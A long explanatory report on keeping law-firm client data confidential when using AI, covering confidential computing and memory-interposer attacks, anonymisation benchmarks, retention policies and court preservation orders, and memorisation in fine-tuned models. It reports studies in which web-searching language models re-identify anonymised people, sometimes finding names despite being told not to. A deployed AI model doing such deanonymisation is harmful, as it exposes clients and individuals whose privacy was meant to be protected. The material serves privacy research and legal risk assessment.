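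Speed is no longer the main objection to this arrangement. Many language-model workloads slow down very little, because most of the extra work lies in moving data between processors (*πCreds*, 2026). Trust remains a question, since the arrangement shifts it from the cloud operator's software to the chip maker (*EnclaveX*, 2026). Recent designs also gave up resistance to physical attacks to gain speed, so customers still have to trust the operator to guard the machines (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026).

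*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks on encrypted memory that researchers demonstrated in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both insert a small device between a computer's memory modules and their slots. The memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, and TEE.fail uses these repetitions to work out secrets. Battering RAM makes several addresses point to one physical location and extracts secrets through the overlap. Chip makers can fix the underlying weakness only by changing the hardware.

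An attacker who uses such a device to extract the attestation key could make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, and the firm's software would send it client files. The attack requires physical access to the machine. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a curious support engineer or a remote intruder on the host. It is weaker against a dishonest employee inside the data centre or an operator that a government compels to help.

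*Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) notes that the hardware also cannot protect data from a flaw in the program that processes it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) warns that an attacker who takes over the protected virtual machine in NVIDIA's system also defeats the protection of the graphics processor. A legal QA system is a large program that reads strangers' documents, so this is a realistic concern.

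The hardware cost of running a model on the firm's own machines depends largely on the model's size. Qwen3-235B, one of the open models that Zhang and colleagues tested, has 235 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it needs about 235 gigabytes of memory just to load, so it requires several data-centre processors. An embedding model with 8 billion parameters, used for search, needs about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on one good graphics card. A small office can therefore afford private search much more easily than a private model that writes well.

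Local hosting keeps files away from outside companies, but *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that local indexes and stored embeddings can still leak. Intruders have recently entered law firms' systems through phishing and phone calls, which work just as well against a server in the office. For a firm without security staff, a well-configured commercial service or private instance is probably safer. Local hosting makes more sense for an organisation that already has secure infrastructure or is bound by protective orders that prohibit outside services.

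### The New Jersey public defenders' library

New Jersey's Office of the Public Defender worked with researchers at Princeton and elsewhere to build the OPD Resource Library, which searches 2,896 appellate briefs from the past 25 years, 168 internal documents and 351 public directives. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* describes the library as a closed system that runs on the state's secure infrastructure, uses open-source models and admits only the office's attorneys. A defender's question, which may reveal the weak point of a case, therefore doesn't go to a commercial model provider.

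The office had first tried Google's NotebookLM, a commercial tool that writes answers, with a small set of relevant briefs as its sources. Experienced defenders asked it 100 questions and found problems in 66 per cent of its answers. It invented or misattributed citations, missed legal distinctions, and gave incomplete or rambling replies. The office chose a search tool instead, for accuracy as well as confidentiality.

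The library shows defenders the original paragraphs with each document's title and filing date. A model writes a short summary to help them choose what to open, but the summary stays hidden until they expand it. It then appears under a warning, and the page prevents copying. This design also reduces the need for a powerful model, because defenders read the source and write the argument.

Over three rounds of testing, defenders submitted 194 queries and judged 66 per cent of the paragraphs they reviewed to be relevant. On the office's own data, E5-mistral, one of the better open embedding models, placed only 42 per cent of the known relevant paragraphs in its top five results. NV-Embed scored 52 per cent, but it had an unfair advantage because the first version of the library used it to choose the paragraphs that defenders marked. Short keyword searches, which many lawyers prefer, failed most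 often, with 38 per cent returning unhelpful results.

The researchers trained a small model on artificial queries written to resemble defenders' queries, which narrowed the gap between it and larger models. On a public version of the test, its score rose from 27 to 36 per cent, almost matching the 37 per cent of a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers compared only openly available search models, so the results do not show how much quality, if any, the office lost by avoiding commercial ones.

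A law firm could copy most of this design for its cleared precedents, including showing sources before summaries, but the access rule would be harder to adopt. A single login for all attorneys was enough in New Jersey because the defenders already shared their briefs with one another. If the firm in the merger example gave every lawyer the same access, its system could show the buyer's team the competitor's cap even if it ran on the most secure machine available.

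## Does removing names make client information safe to send?

New Jersey's defenders keep everything on their own machines. A firm that cannot do this can try to make its documents safe to send by removing identifiers first. Swoopes and colleagues interviewed one lawyer who already does this by hand, and under Alabama's checklist it is an acceptable alternative to consent.

Redaction deletes or blacks out chosen words. Pseudonymisation replaces names with codes such as "Company A" and keeps a separate key so the firm can restore the names in the answer. Anonymisation is far more demanding. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the complete and irreversible removal of any information that could identify a person, directly or indirectly.

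Anonymisation is hard because of indirect identifiers, which are facts that don't identify anyone on their own but may identify a person when combined. For example, sex, birth date and postal code are together enough to single out between 63 and 87 per cent of Americans.

### One paragraph without names

Suppose a lawyer on the competitor's team wants an outside model's opinion on last year's indemnity cap before the competitor buys another company. She replaces every name in her note and is left with this:

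> In March 2025 Company A paid €212 million for Company B, which makes blood tests for racehorses. The founder of Company B held 61 per cent of the shares. Company A agreed to cap the sellers' liability at 12 per cent of the price, or €25.44 million.

Very few companies make blood tests for racehorses, and probably only one was sold in March 2025. A search of the trade press would find the deal, and the price would confirm the match. The announcement names the competitor and the founder. It omits the cap, which the parties kept confidential, but anyone with the note can now link the 12 per cent cap to the competitor.

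Deleting the €212 million price would not help much, because a reader could recover it by dividing the €25.44 million cap by 0.12. The lawyer has to make the facts vaguer instead. "A healthcare company recently bought a private company for between €100 million and €500 million and agreed to a 12 per cent cap" fits many deals. But it also gives the model much less useful information if caps in her client's segment of the market differ from those in healthcare generally.

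### How much automatic redaction misses

Editing thousands of documents this way by hand is impractical. To test software that automates the work, Pilán and colleagues had law students mark the identifying details in 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The researchers counted a detail as hidden only if the software masked every mention of it.

Presidio, a free Microsoft tool, hid 46 per cent of direct identifiers, such as names, and 76 per cent of indirect ones. It missed so many direct identifiers mainly because it had not been trained to find court case numbers, which directly identify the applicant. A law firm's matter numbers could cause the same problem. A general model for finding names, dates and figures hid 94 per cent of direct identifiers and 87 per cent of indirect ones, but more than half of what it masked did not need masking.

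The best system, trained on other judgments from the same court, hid all the direct identifiers and 91.6 per cent of the indirect ones. At that rate, a judgment with 30 indirect identifiers would still contain two or three. The system had the most trouble with personal characteristics and miscellaneous details, which can take almost any form, and with organisations. The name of a regional court, for instance, is a clue to where the applicant lives.

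Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, tested how much a reader could still work out. They ran the same kind of trained system on 144 of the judgments, which mention 586 people, and it hid 99.7 per cent of the direct identifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still inferred about two thirds of the personal facts, including nationality, age and occupation. The best of the other methods cut this to about one third but made the text less useful.

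These figures overstate the danger in two ways. The study gives a person's sex the same weight as a name, so it does not show that two thirds of the people were identifiable. The judgments are also online in full, and *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025), which used the same collection, warns that a model may have seen the originals in training. A more worrying result for law firms is that a method designed to protect the applicant hid 47 per cent of the facts about the applicant but only 36 per cent of the facts about everyone. A lawyer who concentrates on disguising the competitor could easily leave the founder identifiable.

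### Models that search for the missing name

In 2023, language models were still fairly weak at identifying people in text with the names removed. *Anonymity at Risk* (2023) found that the leading models could name people in masked Wikipedia articles but struggled with Swiss court decisions. Models can now search the web. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), a model with web search matched scientists' accounts of their projects in real, anonymised interviews to published papers, and identified 6 of the 24 scientists who had mentioned a specific project.

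Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, ran a larger test with known answers. They generated 822 interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, removed all personal names and told the models to identify each speaker. The five strongest set-ups identified the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of cases.

The researchers then took 143 interviews that at least one model had solved and masked the remaining names and places with Presidio. Average accuracy across 12 set-ups fell only from 75 to 62 per cent, and at least one set-up still identified the speaker in 85.3 per cent of the interviews. The 85.3 per cent figure cannot be generalised to ordinary text, because the sample left out the interviews that had defeated every model and everyone in it had an online presence. Masking failed because Presidio looks for names and similar items, whereas the models worked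 from combinations of details such as a job, a project and a period of time. The same problem applies directly to the racehorse note.

Replacing true details with false ones reduced average accuracy to 34 per cent. Some models attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and kept their original guess. This method is a poor choice for legal work anyway, because false facts can change the answer.

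Telling the models not to identify anybody lowered the rate to 22 per cent, but in 37 per cent of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already come across the name while searching. Any legal QA system that can search the web may therefore send the distinctive facts of a case to a search company, even if its answer names nobody.

The closest evidence for company deals comes from finance. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) anonymised transcripts of calls in which companies discuss their results with investors. GPT-4o-mini could still name 67 per cent of the companies. A stricter method, which repeatedly rewrote the text and checked whether a model could identify the company, reduced this to 9 per cent. A stronger model with web search might well identify more companies than GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

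Both methods also made the transcripts less informative. The researchers had a model rate each company's risk of a credit downgrade and compared the ratings with what happened over the next year. A rating one standard deviation higher went with a 6.1-point rise in the chance of a downgrade when the model read the original, and 4.7 or 4.9 points when it read a masked version. Putting back the numbers, or the names of companies and people, restored more of the lost information than putting back places did. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li and Li, 2026) describes the same conflict between privacy and usefulness in interviews. Its rewriting method keeps more of the useful content than an earlier one at a similar level of privacy, but does not remove the conflict.

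### Sending general questions instead

Another approach is to keep the document on the user's own machine and send out only general questions. *Beyond Local vs. External* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, April 2026) describes a method that does this with two models. A small model on the user's machine turns the confidential question into nine general ones and sends them to a large outside model. The small model then writes the answer from the nine replies and the original question, which never leaves the machine.

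The researchers trained the small model against an attacker. For each confidential question it proposed four sets of general questions, and the attacker, another model, tried to reconstruct the original from each set. A set scored well if it led to a good final answer and badly if the attacker's reconstruction came close:

score = ⅔ × answer quality − ⅓ × leakage

Training alternated for five rounds between the small model, which learned to prefer the best-scoring set to the worst, and the attacker, which trained on the new questions.

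For the legal test, GPT-5 wrote questions and answers from US court decisions. The collection has 12,575 of them, with 2,515 held back for testing. The researchers tried two pairs of local and outside models:

| Local and outside model | Local model alone | General questions | Original question sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen-Turbo | 28.7 | 30.8 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o mini | 28.8 | 29.7 | 30.9 |

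The scores, out of 100, measure how much an answer overlaps with the reference answer in its word sequences. On this measure, the method recovers roughly half of what a user loses by not sending the question out. On a measure that compares meaning, it recovers about three quarters or more. Neither measure tests whether an answer is legally correct, and the study's expert graders saw only the biomedical answers.

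In the privacy test, an attacker who saw the general questions had to pick the court decision behind them from a list that included decoys. Its first choice was right 20 per cent of the time with the Qwen pair and 23 per cent with the other. These results are harder to interpret because Yao and colleagues do not state how long the list was. A 20 per cent success rate would be pure chance with five candidates but a serious leak with a hundred. The comparison with other methods is clearer, and the gain is small. When sensitive details were stripped out before the question was sent and restored afterwards, the attacker was right 23 and 25 per cent of the time, about three points more than with the new method.

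A real provider would also know more than this attacker. It sees which firm's account sent the nine questions and when, and law firms often announce the deals they work on. The provider could make a good guess at the client from questions about liability caps, veterinary products and purchases from founders, even if none of the questions mentioned a racehorse.

The method is also harder to apply to law, because legal rules differ from place to place and its instructions forbid the general questions from mentioning any geographic location. A question about speedy trials in Connecticut has to be sent without naming the state, so the small local model, the weaker of the two, must supply the Connecticut law itself.

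### What counts as identifying in law

Under American ethics rules, information can remain confidential even after the client's name is removed. Comment 4 to Model Rule 1.6 extends the duty of confidentiality to disclosures that could reasonably lead someone to protected information. A lawyer may discuss a hypothetical case only if there is no reasonable likelihood that the listener could identify the client or the situation. The American Bar Association's advisory opinion *Confidentiality Obligations of Lawyers Posting to Listservs* (2024) applies this test to lawyers who ask for help on email discussion lists. The test covers what a reader could infer "then or later", so details that don't identify a client today may do so once search tools improve. Lawyers must take more care when the facts are unusual.

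Even a general question can reveal client information. In the opinion's example, a lawyer asks whether police may search a bin outside a house without a warrant. If readers can tell who the client is, they learn that police searched the client's bin and probably found evidence there. The lawyer then needs the client's informed consent, even if the disclosure does no harm.

Under the opinion, which is about discussion lists rather than AI, a lawyer generally has implied permission to describe an anonymised problem to one outside colleague who will keep it confidential, but not to a large group of strangers. A vendor bound by a strict contract is more like the colleague. Removing names is a sensible extra precaution with such a vendor, but a lawyer using a consumer chatbot is relying on anonymisation alone, and the racehorse note would not be anonymous enough to send.

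In EU data-protection law, the answer depends on who holds the text. The leading case began when the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It sent 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte with a random code in place of each commenter's name, and only the board could match codes to people. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board*, a binding judgment of 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. The comments remain personal data for the board, which has the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, provided that it cannot undo the coding or identify the commenters in another way, such as by cross-checking with other information.

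The judges were interpreting the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, but EU courts read its definitions the same way as the GDPR's. The judges sent the case back to the lower court without settling Deloitte's position. According to the court's press release, *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), the board's duty to inform people about the recipients of their data depended on whether the board could identify them, not on whether Deloitte could.

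If the Frankfurt office replaces the founder's name with "Seller 1" and keeps the key, its GDPR duties therefore continue. The note is probably still personal data for the model provider too, because the provider could find the founder through the racehorse business. Under the judgment, a way of identifying someone does not count if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, but that exception is harder to rely on now that models can search the web. A liability clause with coded party names and no other identifying details might fall outside the GDPR for the provider, unless the provider passes it to someone who can identify the parties.

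The EU may write part of this into the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new definition of personal data. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that member states had dropped it from their draft by February 2026, and Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that the May draft also omitted it. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) describes a compromise proposal of 3 September that would leave the general definition unchanged but state that pseudonymised data is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual.

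Whatever the EU decides, a note that satisfies the GDPR can still breach the firm's duty of confidentiality to the competitor.

### When the answer needs the facts

Removing identifying facts works well when the question is about wording. A lawyer who wants to know whether a cap also limits claims for unpaid tax can send the clause with codes for the parties' names, no date and "X per cent" for the figure, then restore the details when the answer comes back. The answer doesn't depend on those details, and the same is true of most requests to simplify a clause, compare two drafts or explain a legal rule. Somebody should still read the text before sending it, since a definition or footnote can reveal who or what the contract concerns.

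Removing identifying details works badly when the question is whether 12 per cent was a good result. The answer depends on the size of the deal, the industry and the year, which are the facts that identify the competitor. Broad ranges may be enough for a rough answer. They would be useless if the lawyer asked whether a competition authority might block the competitor's next purchase of a racehorse-test maker, because the answer depends on how narrow that market is. In an asylum claim, the country, the date of an arrest and the applicant's political group may both support the claim and identify the applicant.

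For such questions, the lawyer has to use a recipient that is allowed to see the facts, either a vetted service or a model the firm runs itself. If she is unsure whether the edited text still identifies the client, she can give it to a colleague who does not know the matter. If the colleague can identify the client after a few minutes of searching, a model can too.

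## How long should prompts and answers be kept?

A service with access to a client's facts may keep them after it answers. The associate's question about indemnity caps and the clauses the system retrieved can remain in the chat history, the vendor's database and logs, the model provider's abuse-monitoring logs and short-term caches, and each party's backups. How long each copy is kept varies, from at most a day in OpenAI's caches to however long it takes somebody to delete the chat history.

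Small actions can change these periods. *Position* found in October 2025 that Anthropic kept a conversation for up to ten years if the user had rated an answer with a thumbs up or down. OpenAI removes document indexes from its servers 30 days after the customer deletes them, and keeps undeleted indexes indefinitely. A law firm's index will therefore remain on OpenAI's servers if the firm leaves its vendor and the vendor forgets to delete it.

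### What zero data retention covers

OpenAI and Anthropic apply zero data retention only to certain functions, so a vendor covered by it can still leave client information with the provider.

For customers approved for zero data retention, OpenAI keeps prompts and answers out of its monitoring logs and overrides any setting that would save a response. This covers ordinary questions to a model and computing embeddings, but not files, document indexes, saved conversations or agents that OpenAI hosts. Two vendors could therefore both truthfully advertise zero data retention even if one stores the competitor's agreement in its own database and the other stores it in an index at OpenAI. If the tool also sends text to an outside service, that service's terms apply.

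Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists similar gaps in its zero data retention arrangement. Anthropic keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them and batches of queued requests for 29 days. The arrangement also excludes its chat products for businesses, Claude Team and Claude Enterprise, except for the programming tool Claude Code on an Enterprise plan. Lawyers' chats in Claude Enterprise are therefore not covered, even if their firm's programmers have zero data retention.

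Both companies also make exceptions for safety. OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspect images for human review, because US law requires it to report them. Anthropic may keep prompts and answers for up to two years if it flags them as violating its usage policy, and it keeps the results of its safety screening in any case. These exceptions matter more to lawyers than to most customers, because a criminal defence lawyer's questions describe crimes in detail and automated screening may well wrongly flag some of them as misuse.

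The most capable models come with stricter terms. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for at least 30 days by default, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, AWS offered it only to accounts that had agreed to share data with Anthropic.

Businesses objected, and in September Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention on these models for a limited time. In late November 30-day retention was still the default and Anthropic could withdraw the exemption, so the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. OpenAI likewise reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers, after notifying them in writing.

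Both companies are moving towards systems that keep the text in storage the customer controls. In the version that OpenAI announced in August 2026, automated checks look for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of the risk behind an alert. But the "customer" is usually the company that sells the legal QA system, not the law firm. A firm told that the provider keeps nothing should ask whose storage holds its prompts.

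### Reasons to delete

Somebody has to protect a stored prompt for as long as it exists. The leaks at OmniGPT and 302.ai exposed old chats as well as new ones, and prosecutors could read Heppner's exchanges with Claude because he had saved them. The GDPR also forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, and a possible but unspecified future use does not justify keeping the founder's name in old prompts.

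Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, applies this reasoning to OpenAI in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. OpenAI had objected on privacy grounds to handing over its users' chats. Kriger replied that a company that really cared about privacy would not have collected so much data.

The lawsuit he was discussing began in December 2023, when the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. Other publishers brought similar cases, and the plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence of copying. In May 2025 they told the federal court in Manhattan that OpenAI was deleting a significant amount of this data, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Must Preserve Output Data, Magistrate Judge Says*. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users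 had deleted themselves, and almost none of those users were involved in the lawsuit.

The order did not apply to every customer. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the products it affected. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that a later order to hand over chats to the publishers exempted more of these products.

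| OpenAI product | Order to preserve, May 2025 | Order to produce 20 million chats |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Covered | Covered |
| ChatGPT Team (later called Business) | Covered | Exempt |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Exempt | Exempt |
| API without zero data retention | Covered | Exempt |
| API with zero data retention | Exempt | Exempt |

The preservation order therefore applied to a small firm's data on the Team plan just as it did to a consumer's, even though the firm paid for a business product. It also applied to a law firm's data if the firm's vendor used the API on default terms. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve.

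OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to dozens of listed websites. In October 2025 the company said it still held some data from April to September of that year, so an American lawyer who deleted a chat in June 2025 cannot assume that it is gone.

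The dispute over production was separate. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a random sample of 20 million, dating from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang refused and that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

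OpenAI complied, removing or masking identifying details and giving the publishers access under controls meant to stop them from copying irrelevant material. In March 2026 Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million more logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026), again with identifying details removed. The News Plaintiffs (2026) asked for sanctions in July, alleging that OpenAI had misdescribed other stores of logs that it had already de-identified and could search. If they are right, the judge did not know which copies existed, and a customer would be far less likely to find out.

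These orders did not make anyone's chats public, and the controls on the publishers' access do protect users. But masking would do little for a lawyer who had asked ChatGPT about the sale of a company that makes blood tests for racehorses, because that description alone could identify the company.

### Reasons to keep

Lawyers also have duties to keep records. In Germany, section 50 of the Federal Lawyers' Act requires a lawyer to keep a file that gives an orderly and accurate picture of the work, and to retain it for six years from the end of the calendar year in which the matter ended. In US states that have adopted it, the ABA's Model Rule 1.15 requires lawyers to keep records of client money and property for five years after the representation ends. No Model Rule sets a period for the rest of the file, and state requirements vary.

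These rules do not make clear whether a prompt belongs in the file. An answer that a lawyer relied on probably belongs there for the same reason a research memo does, but a badly worded question that she then rewrote probably does not.

A party to an American federal lawsuit has a stricter duty to preserve relevant information, which begins once the party reasonably expects the case. Lawyers call this preservation a litigation hold. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in force in its present form since December 2015, a judge can step in if a party loses electronic information because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the information can't be replaced. The harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to assume the information was unfavourable, require proof that the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. A firm may therefore delete prompts on a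 routine schedule, but it needs a way to suspend the schedule for a particular matter on the day a dispute appears.

The best reason to keep records is that an ethical wall can fail unnoticed. If the competitor's clause enters the associate's prompt and every trace of the prompt is deleted that night, the firm cannot find out whether the buyer's team saw the 12 per cent cap. It cannot tell the competitor what happened, and it cannot document the breach, which the GDPR requires it to do if personal data was involved. The records can also clear the firm if the competitor later suspects a leak, because a complete log shows which passages the system sent to the model for the buyer's team.

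A firm can meet all of these needs with its own records, so none of them justifies letting the model provider keep a copy.

### The Justice Department memorandum

On 3 December 2026 the US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. These evaluations can influence whether prosecutors charge a company. Robinson (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that reprices a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight. If that deal leads to an investigation, prosecutors should ask whether the company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people told the agent and what it did.

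Under the memorandum, prosecutors should examine choices such as zero data retention, asking whether they were reasonable given the risks of the use and whether the company kept other evidence. Prosecutors may also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

None of this obliges a company to keep prompts. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, quotes the memorandum's statement that it "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure. A company hoping for leniency will still take the questions seriously. Most legal questions carry less risk than an agent that signs contracts, and confidentiality is a good reason not to leave them with a provider. The company should record that reason when it makes the choice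 and keep its own log. Robinson notes that it is not yet clear how prosecutors will treat retention choices that companies made to comply with privacy laws.

### What a deletion certificate can promise

Protective orders and client contracts often require a party to certify that it has deleted, or can delete, confidential material. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, the defendant had failed to certify, among other safeguards, that he "can delete all Confidential Information from the AI tool". He said he could erase the case folder and the outputs on his own machine, but Robinson quotes him as saying that he "cannot independently certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup systems".

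A large law firm would have much the same difficulty, because it relies on the provider for information about backups. Even a careful promise can turn out to be false. Anyone who certified in early May 2025 that OpenAI would erase their API prompts within 30 days was relying on its published policy, which the preservation order then suspended.

A deletion certificate should distinguish what the firm has done from what it has been promised. Suppose the firm deletes an opponent's documents from an index at OpenAI on 1 June, and the vendor's contract says it keeps backups for 90 days. The firm can state that it deleted the documents on 1 June, that OpenAI's terms call for removal by 1 July, and that the vendor's last backup should expire on 30 August. It should add that documents could be kept longer if material is flagged or a court orders it. If a proposed protective order requires an unconditional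 guarantee of deletion, the firm should negotiate the wording before agreeing, because it cannot verify such a guarantee for a hosted model.

### A retention plan for the merger

In this example, the associate in Frankfurt asks her question on 8 December 2026 and the buyer's matter ends in 2027. The firm wants the model provider to keep nothing and wants to be able to show later who saw what.

| Record | Who holds it | When it goes |
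|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer at the model provider | Nobody, apart from a temporary cache | Cache expires by 9 December 2026 |
| Full text of the question, retrieved passages and answer | The firm, encrypted with its own key | 8 June 2027 |
| The answer she relied on, with its sources | The buyer's matter file | 31 December 2033 |
| Audit record without the text | The firm's risk team | 31 December 2033 |

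The first row is true only if the vendor's contract with the provider includes zero data retention and the vendor uses only functions and models that qualify for it. The document index must stay out of the provider's storage, and the firm should switch off web search. The vendor must also write the chat history to the firm's storage instead of keeping a copy.

Six months for the full text is a judgement, not a legal standard. DocketWise took about five months to confirm the extent of its breach, and logs that expired after 30 days would have been gone by then. After six months, a much smaller audit record is enough for most purposes:

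```
time:      8 December 2026, 15:02
user:      associate 417, buyer's team
searched:  cleared precedents
sent:      document 20817, version 2, passages 4 and 9
refused:   document 11502 (no access)
model:     name and version, zero data retention
```

This record reveals no deal terms, but the "refused" line shows that a restricted document exists. If a wall fails, the full-text log will also contain the leaked clause. Only people who work for neither client should be able to read either log. They must also be able to suspend deletion for a single matter when a dispute begins.

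The plan makes the firm the main holder of the evidence, so thieves and investigators will come to the firm for it. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Tells Prosecutors to Gather Information from Subject Companies* (2017) describes a memorandum that told federal prosecutors to ask an organisation for its data before asking its cloud provider. This helps the firm, which learns of the demand and can claim privilege before anyone reads the text. But if the firm's security is weak, the plan would replace the provider's log with one that is easier to steal.

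Even with zero data retention, a firm has to trust the provider's claim that it stores nothing, and safety exceptions can allow the provider to keep a flagged prompt for two years. One preservation order in 2025 did not apply to customers with zero data retention, but that result does not bind a judge in another case. The firm may also be unable to use the newest models with zero data retention if its vendor does not qualify for an exemption.

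Deleting the full text also has a drawback. If the buyer sues in 2029 over advice based on an answer that the associate never filed, the audit record will show which passages the model received but not the answer it produced. And if the competitor leaves the firm and asks it to erase everything about the competitor, the firm can delete the agreement but will want to keep the line that mentions document 11502 as its evidence that the wall worked.

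## Can client data improve a model without being exposed?

A firm that keeps its lawyers' questions, the system's answers and the drafts its lawyers corrected has a detailed record of how they work. It could use that record for fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Vendors would like the same material from all their customers. But the data that makes fine-tuning valuable is "often the data that cannot leave the building", as *TRAP* (2026) observes of patient records and hiring files.

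### What is there to gain?

In 2024 OpenAI reported that lawyers preferred answers from a model customised for Harvey over GPT-4's in 97 per cent of comparisons. The added training text was US case law, which is public. New Jersey's researchers improved their small search model by training it on artificial queries, so they did not need defenders' real questions.

Fine-tuning has produced large gains on narrow tasks in other fields. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, trained a 20-billion-parameter model to sort bank customers' queries by topic, raising its accuracy from 56 per cent to between 91 and 94 per cent. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained a small model on discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. A standard score for how closely its follow-up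 plans matched the doctors' rose from 0.52 to 0.71.

A law firm should expect a smaller gain from training. An untrained model does badly on these tasks partly because it doesn't know the bank's labels or the hospital's format, but a good commercial model can already draft a contract and can read the firm's precedents in the prompt. None of these figures measures how much training on confidential client files would add.

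Human ratings can also greatly improve a model. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human demonstrations and rankings by hired contractors, to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A vendor could pay lawyers to rate answers about invented deals, but it cannot easily buy the terms that parties to private deals actually agreed, and those terms are what clients most want to protect.

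### Five uses in one clause

A phrase such as "to improve our services" in a vendor's contract may cover several very different uses of client data. These uses differ in who could learn the competitor's terms and in whether anyone can reverse the use later.

| Use | What happens to the competitor's agreement | Who could learn its terms | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a shared model | It changes the parameters of a model that many customers use | Any of those customers | Retrain the model without it |
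| Tuning a model for one firm | It changes parameters that only this firm uses | Any lawyer at the firm, including the buyer's team | Delete the tuned version or retrain it |
| Learning from ratings and corrections | A lawyer's edit carries its wording into the training data | Anyone who uses the resulting model | Delete the edits and retrain |
| Usage statistics | It adds to a total, such as the number of contracts searched | Readers of the totals, if few clients contribute | Leave it out of future totals |
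| Saving past work for retrieval | It stays in an index as a document | Anyone whom the access rules admit | Delete the document and its embeddings |

Of these uses, only retrieval lets a firm decide which people may see each document. A model's parameters do not record which client each fact came from, so a firm cannot apply an ethical wall to them.

Even a short correction can contain a client's entire secret, as when a lawyer changes a confidential figure in a draft from "15 per cent" to "12 per cent". Usage statistics can also reveal a good deal about clients if they cover what people search for, though statistics about response times or crashes reveal almost nothing.

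### Measuring memorisation with planted secrets

Models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct token more probable. A model can predict most of a liability clause from general patterns of language, but it can reliably predict a bank account number only by memorizing it.

In 2019 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed measuring how much a model memorises by planting an invented secret, called a canary, in its training data and then trying to extract it from the finished model. In 2021 Carlini and another team recovered hundreds of passages of training data word for word from GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Research in 2022 linked memorisation to larger models, repeated text and longer prompts. Those models had trained mainly on public web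 text, so the studies showed that extraction was possible but not how often it would happen after fine-tuning on a firm's files.

Even when a model doesn't produce a secret, the auditor can check whether it finds the secret suspiciously probable. Suppose the secret is a four-digit code. The auditor ranks all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gives them and computes the exposure:

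exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true code)

A code ranked first scores 13.3, the maximum here, and one ranked hundredth scores 6.6. An untrained model would usually rank the true code somewhere in the middle, which gives it a score of about 1.

Schwarzschild and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, found that the result depends heavily on how the auditor plants the secret. In their experiments, each training example had an input and a desired answer, and the answer always contained a secret code. When the input also contained the code, the model learned to copy it. The median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances in training when the researchers tested the model without the code in the input. When they left the code out of the training inputs too, the median reached the maximum within 16 appearances.

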